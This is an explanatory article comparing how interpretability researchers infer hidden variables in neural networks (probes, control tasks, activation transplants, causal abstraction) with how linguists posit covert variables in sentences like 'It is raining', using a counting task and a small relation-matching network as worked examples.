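# Evidence for internal variables in neural networks and tests for positing them

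## What does it mean to say that a network or a sentence contains a hidden variable?

A variable is something that can take different values while keeping one role in a process. The speed of a car is a variable, and 50 kilometres an hour is one of its values. Usually somebody has written the variable down, as a name in a program or a letter in an equation, but researchers in two fields also posit variables that nobody wrote down. Those who study artificial neural networks may conclude that a trained network has a variable for a quantity such as a running count, although no programmer put one there. Linguists and philosophers of language may conclude that the structure of a sentence includes a variable for a place or a time, although no word in the sentence expresses it.

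The evidence in both fields is often co-variation, meaning that one thing changes regularly with another. When a researcher varies the input to a network, part of the network changes in step with the count. In a sentence, the place that hearers understand changes in step with a quantifier, a word such as "every" or "none". Researchers in each field dispute how far co-variation justifies positing a variable, and the meaning of "variable" differs slightly between the two.

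### Networks, activations and hidden states

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, usually applies another simple function, and outputs a single number, called its activation. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Training sets them through many small corrections. After training they stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses $a_i(x)$ for the activation of neuron $n_i$ at input $x$, and $a(x)$ for the vector, or ordered list, of all the internal activations at that input.

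Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small case as three equations, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$ and $Y = f_3(H_2)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations of the layers in between. A layer's activations form a vector called the hidden state. "Hidden" means only that the layer lies between input and output. A researcher can read every number in the vector without knowing what the numbers represent.

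Many networks process sequences of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or arbitrary symbols, and predict the next token. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time and updates a hidden state, $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$, where $h_t$ is the old hidden state and $x_t$ is the current token. It predicts the next token from $h_{t+1}$ alone, so that vector must hold everything the network retains about earlier tokens. A transformer, the design behind large language models, has access to the whole history of tokens at every step. Its prediction is a function of $[x_1, x_2, ..., x_t]$, and an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the computation at the current one. A transformer can therefore recompute a running total at each step instead of carrying it forward.

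### A counting task

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks and small transformers on a simple counting task. After a start token, the network receives some number of D tokens and then a trigger token, T. It must then produce as many R tokens as there were Ds, followed by an end token. With two Ds, the sequence between the start and end tokens is D D T R R. The researchers drew the number of Ds at random from 1 to 20 but left 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training, to test whether the networks could handle numbers they hadn't been trained on. A trial counted as correct only if the network predicted every R and the end token.

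The task comes from research on people whose language lacks explicit number words. It suits the question of hidden variables because the network likewise has no token for "two" or "seven", and no label in the training data gives the quantity. Variants of the task make it harder to succeed without tracking the quantity. One variant uses the same token in both halves of the sequence, so that token adds to the count before T and subtracts from it afterwards. Another places meaningless filler tokens among the Ds. Without the filler, the number of Ds so far matches the position in the sequence exactly, and a network could rely on position instead.

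Grant and colleagues consider three programs that could do this task. The first, the Up-Down program, has two variables. Count goes up with each D and down with each R, and Phase records whether T has appeared. The Up-Up program also has Phase, but it counts Ds and Rs separately and stops when the two counts are equal. At every step, the third program goes back over the whole sequence, gives each D the value 1 and each R the value −1, and adds them up instead of keeping a tally. On a sequence with two Ds, the three programs run as follows.

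| Token just processed | Phase | Up-Down: Count | Up-Up: tally of Ds, tally of Rs | Third program: sum over the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | before T | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| D | before T | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| D | before T | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| T | after T | 2 | 2, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| R | after T | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| R | after T | 0 | 2, 2 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

After the last row, all three programs output the end token. They behave the same way, and the sum in the third program equals the Count in the first at every step, but only the first program stores that number between steps. Grant and colleagues also point out that each program has infinitely many trivial rewritings, such as one that adds 1 to the Count and immediately subtracts it. They treat two programs as the same when the two do not differ in cause and effect.

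### A sentence about rain

The linguistic example is the sentence "It is raining". A speaker ordinarily means that it is raining in a particular place, which was Palo Alto in the philosopher John Perry's original scenario. The verb form gives the time, but no word gives the place. *Weather predicates, binding, and radical contextualism* (Elbourne, 2020) uses the term "implicit content" for material that hearers understand as part of what a speaker said although no word or part of a word seems to express it. Similarly, someone who answers a question about a dinner party with "Everyone is having a good time" means everyone at the party, not everyone in the world.

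Some linguists and philosophers hold that "It is raining" contains an unpronounced element for the place where it is raining. Others hold that the grammar supplies no such element, and that hearers add the place by the same general reasoning they use to make sense of any remark. Cappelen and Lepore, in *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, deny that the place is part of the sentence's content. On their account, the content is location-neutral, and audiences look for a location because who gets wet depends on where it rains.

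### Three senses of "variable"

In computer programming, a variable is a storage place that operations read and write. *Assignment and Local State*, part of Abelson and Sussman's programming textbook, describes a simplified bank account whose variable balance starts at 25. Withdrawing 20 leaves 5 there, and then withdrawing 10 leaves −5. The name refers to the same place throughout, as GNU's *Names, Locations, Values and Environments* explains for the programming language Scheme, and only the contents change.

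A storage place has an identity separate from its contents. If Peter and Paul each see a balance of $100, they could have separate accounts or share one. According to the textbook, finding out which requires changing one balance and seeing whether the other changes too.

The word "variable" has a different meaning in a causal model, which is a mathematical description of what depends on what in some system. Its variables are the quantities the modeller has chosen to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if somebody presses the igniter and is zero otherwise. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. With the knob at 3 and everything else in place, the gas level and the flame are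 both 3 and the meat is well done. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the equations for the others unchanged. If somebody forces the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. The grill does not need to store any of these numbers. A quantity belongs in the model because of what it depends on and what depends on it, and the modeller may leave things out, as this model leaves out oxygen.

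The third sense belongs to logic, where a variable is a placeholder that a quantifier can bind. An example is the formula $\forall x\,Rx$, "for every x, it is raining in x", where x ranges over Trondheim, Dubrovnik and Hamburg. In $Rx$ alone, x is free, and the formula is neither true nor false until x gets a value from a function called a variable assignment. The quantifier $\forall x$ binds the x in its scope, the part of the formula that it governs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), the whole formula is true if $Rx$ holds whichever object in the domain is assigned to x, with the values of the other variables unchanged. Here that means checking each of the three cities while keeping the meaning of "raining" fixed. These assignments are not events in time, and nothing causes x to have a particular value.

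Researchers who study networks mostly have the first two senses in mind and move freely between them. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the field's assumptions, describes the common view that networks represent many "variables of the computation" as directions in activation space, which sounds like the programming sense. On the causal reading, however, the claim that a network contains variables can become trivial. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$ in the three-equation network above as the variables of a causal model, so every hidden activation is already part of a variable. The claim becomes informative when the variable comes from a simpler description than the network itself. Grant and colleagues accordingly take their hypothesis from programming and their standard of success from causal modelling. They define a neural variable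 as a subspace of the hidden state (a set of directions, not necessarily a single neuron) that aligns causally with a variable in a symbolic program such as Up-Down.

Linguists who posit an unpronounced variable usually mean a variable in the third sense. They locate it in logical form, the level of sentence structure that determines what a sentence means, and call it covert because no word expresses it. "Binding" has a matching ambiguity between two operations, either of which a system could perform without the other. In name-value binding, a program stores a value under a name so that it can retrieve the value by that name later. In quantifier binding, a quantifier such as "every" controls the value of a variable in its scope, so that the value changes with each instance.

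### Dividing memory into variables

The comparison between activations and a program's variables owes much to Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Olah likens mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, to working out what a compiled program does from its machine code alone. The parameters correspond to the code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A variable, or memory location, corresponds to a neuron or to a direction in activation space.

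A reader learns very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. The programmer can go by the variable names, but a reverse engineer has no names and starts with a long stretch of unmarked memory. The reverse engineer must first divide that memory into pieces that make sense separately, then work out what each piece means. Olah argues that the same two tasks arise for networks. A vector of thousands of activations has too many possible states for anybody to study one by one, so it is manageable only if it breaks down into parts that a person can understand independently.

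For ordinary programs the first task is often easy. Processors operate on bytes, so programmers and compilers tend to keep one item of information in one byte or a run of neighbouring bytes. Similarly, each neuron in a network applies a function to its own total, separately from the other neurons, which can make a meaningful property of the input more likely to line up with a single neuron. Olah concedes that many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, still count the division of a network into parts as an open problem. They go further than Olah and question whether a network has one true division, since a division that helps predict outputs may not be the best one for another purpose.

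The second task, assigning meanings, requires careful wording because interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the input that it responds to. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the two using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the thing in the network that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In the counting task, the content would be the number of Ds that still lack a matching R, and the vehicle would be some neuron or set of directions in the hidden state. The claim that the network has a count variable is about a vehicle, since the count itself would be there in the sequence even if nothing in the network tracked it.

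### The two inferences

Suppose a researcher feeds a trained network many sequences from the counting task and records its activations. The researcher finds a neuron or direction whose activation rises with each D and falls with each R, whatever the length of the sequence, and concludes that the network has a variable for the count, located in that neuron or direction.

Jason Stanley popularized the sentence "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains." On its natural reading, the rain falls wherever John is at the time. Ostertag, in a review of Stanley's *Language in Context*, notes that the sentence is false if John smokes in Manhattan and the rain starts in Boston instead. The place therefore varies with the occasions that "every time" ranges over. A linguist concludes that the logical form of "it rains" includes an unpronounced variable for place, which the quantifier "every time" controls.

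Each conclusion goes beyond the observation, so it needs a further premise. In the first case, the observation is that a component changes with the count, and the conclusion is that this component functions as a count variable in producing the Rs. In the second, the observation is that the place changes with the quantifier, and the conclusion is that the sentence's structure contains something for the quantifier to bind.

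## What does it show that a component changes in step with the input?

The most direct way to measure co-variation is to run a network on inputs that differ in one respect and compare the activations. In the counting task, D D and D D D differ by one token. One version of the task has three interchangeable kinds of D. If a neuron's activation rises by about the same amount whenever the researcher adds a D, and does not change when the researcher swaps one kind of D for another, the neuron co-varies with the count. Such comparisons are easy to build for artificial tasks. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they are much harder to find elsewhere, since few pairs of ordinary sentences differ in only one property.

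With many inputs, a researcher can calculate the correlation between a neuron's activation and the property of interest. In early studies, researchers inspected neurons by eye. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 2015 and 2016 looked through the neurons of recurrent networks one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

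Inspecting single neurons misses any quantity spread over several of them. A probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the activations, can detect such quantities. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden state for each, and labels each state with the true value of the property. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state. It takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. If the predictions are good, researchers call the property decodable. Barez and colleagues date the method's peak to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to find many decodable properties, from grammatical categories to sentence length.

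### Why decoding comes cheaply

Mutual information gives one way to state what a good probe shows. For a property $Z$ and a hidden state $h$, it is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the hidden state is known and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the number of Ds is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, $H(Z)$ is about 4.3 bits. If every input produces a distinct hidden state, the state identifies the input and the input determines the count, so $H(Z \mid h)$ is zero and the hidden state contains all 4.3 bits. It also contains full information about any other property the input determines, even one irrelevant to the task.

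Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because processing a sentence cannot add information about it and a reversible process cannot lose any. They assumed that the process is reversible, meaning that different sentences always give different hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this assumption holds with probability one for standard transformer language models.

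Nikolaou and colleagues' proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their hidden states at the last token. This distance is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some parameters give the two prompts different hidden states, so it is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same hidden state, which would be a collision, and the proof shows that ordinary training does not lead to parameters that do. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no collisions. The theorem does not cover recurrent networks, and its conclusion can fail when activations are rounded coarsely.

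All this concerns what somebody could decode in principle, perhaps with an enormous lookup table. A small probe with limited training data might still fail on an untrained network, which would make its success on a trained one informative, but often it succeeds on both. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes on a network trained to generate molecules and on the same architecture with random weights. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, but the probes were insensitive to what training had changed.

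*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found a similar result with numbers in base 8, where the remainder after division by 8 is the last digit. A linear probe decoded this remainder perfectly from an untrained network, and also from the raw digits alone. Training made a difference only for targets that combine several digits. The paper concludes that decoding results on such tasks count as evidence of learning only after comparison with both an untrained network and the raw digits.

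*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time still reported brain regions that predicted social emotions.

### The dispute over powerful probes

A probe is a trained model, so a high score might reflect what the probe has learned and not how the network organizes its information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying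 the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is hardly better than the linear one at parts of speech but far better at memorizing arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present.

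Pimentel and colleagues objected to using weak probes. A probe's error sets a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so anyone who wants to know how much information is present should use the best probe available. They also saw no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since knowing a language involves a good deal of memorization. Pimentel and colleagues accepted an awkward consequence of their position, that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They suggested that researchers really wanted to measure ease of extraction, and that nobody had defined it properly.

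*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defined information by how much a probe can learn from limited data. On this measure, processing can increase the available information, because it can make a property easier to learn. Control tasks also had problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that other evidence suggested could learn little by itself, yet the method still reached 74.48% on a control task. The paper considers the possibility that the hidden states already contain what the control task requires. Although the tags are random, they depend on the word's identity, which a hidden state may make very easy to read.

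Researchers still use control tasks, now mostly to filter out false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) counts an answer as decodable only if a non-linear probe beats its control by a set margin. This rule caught six cases in which the probe had only learned a shortcut. The argument about probe size has faded, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still lists as unsolved the broader problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

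### Count or position?

Even a simple, selective probe can pick up the wrong property if two properties vary together in the test inputs. In D D D, the third token is also the third D, so a neuron that only tracks position in the sequence will look like it counts Ds. No amount of such data can distinguish the two. Adding filler tokens, written V, separates position from count, since the third token in D V D is only the second D.

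| Position after the start token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence without filler | D | D | D | D | D |
| Ds so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sequence with filler | V | D | V | V | D |
| Ds so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At position 5, a neuron that tracks position has the same activation in both sequences, but a counter is at 5 in one and at 2 in the other.

In the second half of the task, after the trigger, the count falls while the position keeps rising, which rules out a neuron that tracks position alone. But without filler, a sequence with $n$ Ds always has its last R at position $2n + 1$, so the number of Rs still to come at position $p$ is $2n + 1 - p$. A network that retained $n$ and had access to the position could therefore stop in the right place without keeping a tally.

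Adding filler doesn't remove the correlation between position and count either. In Grant and colleagues' filler sequences, each token before the trigger had a 0.2 probability of being the filler token, V. If positions 1 to 20 are equally common and the fillers fall independently, position and count still have a correlation of about 0.96, so a single overall correlation will barely distinguish a counter from a position tracker. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the count while holding position fixed, or the reverse.

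Grant and colleagues found signs that the confound affects what networks learn, as well as what researchers see. They hypothesized that transformers use the program that sums over the whole history, and tested this by transplanting the values being added from one sequence to another. Transformers with access to token positions behaved as the program predicts in 80.0% of trials when trained without filler and 93.5% when trained with it. Grant and colleagues infer that the networks trained without filler relied partly on position.

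The same kind of control is useful in much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from a state's position in the reasoning alone. The paper compared each probe with a control whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position, so position alone couldn't give the real probe an advantage. All 50 main probes still beat their controls.

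Many properties besides position can mislead a probe in this way. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained an artifact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then probed the classifier for the artifact, using test images in which the lens appeared mostly alongside melanoma. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in these images rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe assigned the lens more and more importance, although the classifier did not change and could not have learned to rely on it. Their method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the candidate properties at once, attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens.

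### Neurons 12 and 18

Even after the researcher has dealt with these confounds, a neuron that follows the count closely may play little part in producing the output. Grant and colleagues give an example from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a hidden state of 20 units. When plotted over the course of a trial, the activations of neurons 12 and 18 were visibly and highly correlated with the count, so these neurons looked like natural candidates for the Count variable of the Up-Down program.

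To test this, the researchers took the activations of both neurons at one point in one sequence and transplanted them into the network while it was processing another. If the two neurons held the count, a transplant from a point where the count was 7 to one where it was 3, for example, should have made the network continue as if the count were 7. The network produced exactly the predicted tokens in only 39.9% of trials. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as always being one too many, that might have suggested a slightly different variable.

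Neurons 12 and 18 may still contribute to counting. Many of the neurons in that network appear to contribute to the count, and changing two while the others keep their old activations may leave the network with a mixture that corresponds to no count. The result does show that the two neurons are not enough to carry the variable, although a reader of the plot would naturally have concluded that they were. The plot also averaged only trials with 15 Ds, so it could not show whether a neuron has the same activation at a count of 5 in a short sequence as in a long one.

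Activity throughout a model can also co-vary with a property even if only part of the model has causal influence. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could decode a property at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, but interventions on that property worked only in a limited region. A probe restricted to a single direction pointed to layers 0 to 15 but did not pick out layer 5, where the effect was centred.

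*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a proposition that a property can be perfectly decodable from a representation even if changing its value there would not affect the output. For example, a network could have an extra neuron that copies the count exactly but has outgoing weights of zero, so deleting it would not change the output.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to list criteria that a component must meet to represent a property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a strict definition.

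- **Information:** the component's activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the component can get the property wrong for a particular input.

A successful probe is enough to establish Information. To establish Use, researchers must also change the activations so that the property is harder to decode while other properties stay intact, and the output must then get worse in the way expected from losing that property. Consider a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should leave it unable to choose between "waves" and "wave". If it switched to an unrelated verb instead, its performance would also suffer, but that would not be evidence that it had been using this information.

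The criterion of Misrepresentation exists because people cite representations to explain failures as well as successes. Harding's example is a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test that explanation by altering the hidden state to mark "waltzes" as a noun and checking whether the judgement improves. The equivalent in the counting task would be a network that produces five Rs after six Ds. If a probe reads 5 from the hidden state at the trigger, the network may have miscounted, or the probe's reading may be wrong. Setting the supposed count to 6 and checking for a sixth R would help to determine which explanation is right.

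Co-variation can therefore establish Information but not the other two. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains that carrying information is not enough for representation, because almost everything correlates with something and so carries information about it. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody who navigates by the map relies on that information. Yetman therefore also requires that the state play a causal role in behaviour related to the property.

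Harding's account also clarifies what the dispute over probes is about. On this view, a probe stands in for the layers after the hidden state, which read it in a way nobody knows exactly. A control task rules out probes that work by memorizing, on the assumption that the later layers do not work that way. A probe can miss information the network uses if it is too simple to match the later layers, or find information the network cannot read if it is too powerful.

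Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of two properties a component represents if the two are so closely correlated that a researcher can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other. "The third D" and "the third token" may be such a pair for a network that has only processed Ds without filler.

### Who chooses the variable?

A further objection is that, before measuring anything, researchers decide which property to vary, which differences to treat as irrelevant and which labels the probe must predict. They look for a count because they have a word for it and built the task around it. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as proposing concepts that a network might use and then searching for components that correspond to them. They warn that networks may use quite different concepts. A small transformer that learned modular addition (addition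 that wraps round, as on a clock face) used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

In the counting task, when the same token is used in both halves of the sequence, one kind of recurrent network follows a path that matches neither the Up-Down program nor the Up-Up program in any simple way. Grant and colleagues saw this by plotting the network's hidden state along the directions in which it varied most. In the first half, the state moves along a line. At the trigger, it jumps back to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction again. Its speed and stopping point in the second half depend on how many tokens the network has to produce. A researcher who looked only for a falling count could easily have missed this.

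Plotting the directions of greatest variation is also open to the objection, since it assumes that whatever varies most matters most. Other methods that find variables without labels make similar assumptions, for instance that the variables are statistically independent. Researchers have to choose the assumption, and they usually judge it by whether it gives sensible results on familiar cases.

The objection is strongest against evidence from decoding alone. If nearly every property of the input is decodable, researchers will seem to find nearly every variable they look for, and their findings will mostly reflect what they chose to look for. The objection is weaker against a test that a hypothesis can fail. Grant and colleagues chose the count and the two neurons that seemed to track it best, but they could not choose the result of 39.9%. Researchers' preferences still decide which hypotheses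 get tested. For that reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative accounts of the computation, and not only against chance.

It also helps to measure how much a set of proposed variables leaves out. Rane and colleagues' method measures the share of a layer's variation that none of the candidate properties explains. A large share may mean that the list omits an important property, or that a listed property is present in a form too non-linear for the method to detect. That is a reason to keep looking, but the measurement doesn't indicate what to look for.

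## How does an intervention test for a variable?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input while setting part of its hidden state to the value it had on another input. Because the input stays the same, any change in the output comes from the part that was replaced. Grant, Goodman and McClelland did this when they copied the activations of neurons 12 and 18 from one sequence into another.

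### The steps of a transplant

The researcher starts with an algorithm the network might follow and a component that might hold one of the algorithm's variables. For example, the algorithm could be the Up-Down program from the counting task, and the component could be a set of neurons that might hold Count.

1. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say D D D D D, and records the component's activations. Count is now 5, and the trigger T has not appeared.
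2. The researcher runs the network on a base input, say D D D T R. Count is now 2, so the network would normally produce two more Rs and the end token.
3. Before the network continues, the researcher overwrites the component with the recorded activations. All the other activations keep their values from the base input.
4. The researcher makes the matching change in the program, setting Count to 5 and leaving Phase at "after T". The program then produces five more Rs and the end token.
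5. The researcher checks whether the network does the same.

With these inputs, copying the entire hidden state of a recurrent network would also copy Phase, and the network would continue as if T had not appeared yet. Five more Rs are therefore evidence that the component carries the count separately from the phase.

Researchers also run such experiments on large language models, where the method is often called activation patching. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, describes a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researcher copies one component's activations from the France run into the Germany run and checks whether the output shifts towards "Paris". A shift is evidence that the component matters, but it doesn't identify a variable, since copying every activation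 in a layer would also produce "Paris". To support a claim about a variable, researchers need an algorithm that predicts the result of each intervention, including cases where the result should differ from both original outputs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with only a few units. The network receives four numbers, here always 0 or 1, and checks whether the relation between the first two matches the relation between the last two. The right answer is "match" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "no match" otherwise. Psychologists use a version with pictures because it requires comparing relations and not just objects. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not.

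The hypothesised algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The output $C$ is 1, meaning "match", if $B_1 = B_2$.

The network has two hidden layers of four units each. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$, $h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$.

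The second hidden layer computes

$g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, $g_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$, $g_3 = h_1 + h_2$, $g_4 = h_3 + h_4$.

The output is $y = \text{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99g_3 - 0.99g_4)$, where 0 means "match" and any positive number means "no match".

The last two weights must be negative. On the input 0, 1, 0, 1, both pairs are unequal, so the answer should be "match". The second hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 1, and $y = \text{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$, which is correct. With weights of +0.99, $y$ would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong. The weights are −0.99 rather than −1 so that a mismatch leaves a small positive output, $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$.

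Together, $h_1$ and $h_2$ act as the variable $B_1$. Both are 0 when $x_1 = x_2$, $h_1$ is 1 if $x_1$ is larger, and $h_2$ is 1 if $x_2$ is larger. The later layers use only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, so they don't distinguish which input is larger. The table shows one transplant, with inputs adapted from an example with triangles and squares in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

| Run | Input | $B_1$, $B_2$ | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | Answer |
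|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no match |
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no match |
| Base, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | match |

In the algorithm, the transplant changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0. $B_2$ is already 0, so the algorithm predicts "match". The network also outputs "match". Both original runs ended in "no match", so the transplant cannot simply have carried over the source's answer.

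### Interchange intervention accuracy

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ordered pairs of a base and a source. Transplanting $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives the predicted answer for all 256. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this kind of score interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The 39.9% for neurons 12 and 18 was an IIA. Other candidates for $B_1$ in the small network score as follows.

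| Units transplanted as $B_1$ | Successes out of 256 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 256 | 100% |
| $h_1$ alone | 176 | 68.75% |
| $g_3$ alone | 160 | 62.5% |
| none | 128 | 50% |

The last row gives the baseline without a transplant. The answer still agrees with the prediction whenever the base and the source have the same value of $B_1$, which is half the time, so an accuracy of 62.5% is less impressive than it sounds.

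The intervention on $g_3$ shows that a unit can co-vary perfectly with $B_1$ without playing the same role in the computation. This unit is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, so a probe could read $B_1$ from it without error. The output also depends on $g_3$, but $g_1$ and $g_2$ have already compared the two pairs, and they keep their old values when the researcher changes $g_3$. If the base input is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the researcher sets $g_3$ to 1, the algorithm predicts "no match" but the network still answers "match". A unit with no effect on the output would score even lower, at 50%, the same as with no transplant.

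Interchange interventions are therefore a strict test of Harding's criterion of Use, because the output has to change in the particular way we would expect if the network used the variable. They also create cases of Misrepresentation. In the transplant above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were equal, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ had the values they have for an unequal pair, and the network gave the answer that would be correct if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were unequal.

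A network that gets every ordinary answer right may not have a high IIA. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that has perfect accuracy on its task but gives a wrong output after an interchange intervention. Training can raise a network's IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a small network that already computed whether both of its inputs were 1. Training it on the results of interchange interventions raised its IIA to 100% without changing its ordinary answers. Two networks can therefore give the same ordinary answers even if only one of them contains the variable.

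### Causal abstraction

When an algorithm and a network agree about all the matched interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as an equation:

$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$

Here $L$ is the low-level model (the network), $H$ is the high-level model (the algorithm), and $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$. The function $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

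On the left side of the equation, the researcher runs the altered network and then translates the result. In the last row of the transplant table, this gives $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$. On the right side, the researcher first translates the intervention into "set $B_1$ to 0" and then runs the algorithm. The algorithm computes $B_2 = 0$ from the base input and $C = 1$ from $B_1$ and $B_2$, so the two sides agree. If the equation held only when nobody intervened, the algorithm would correctly summarize how the network's parts co-vary, but it might be wrong about what causes what.

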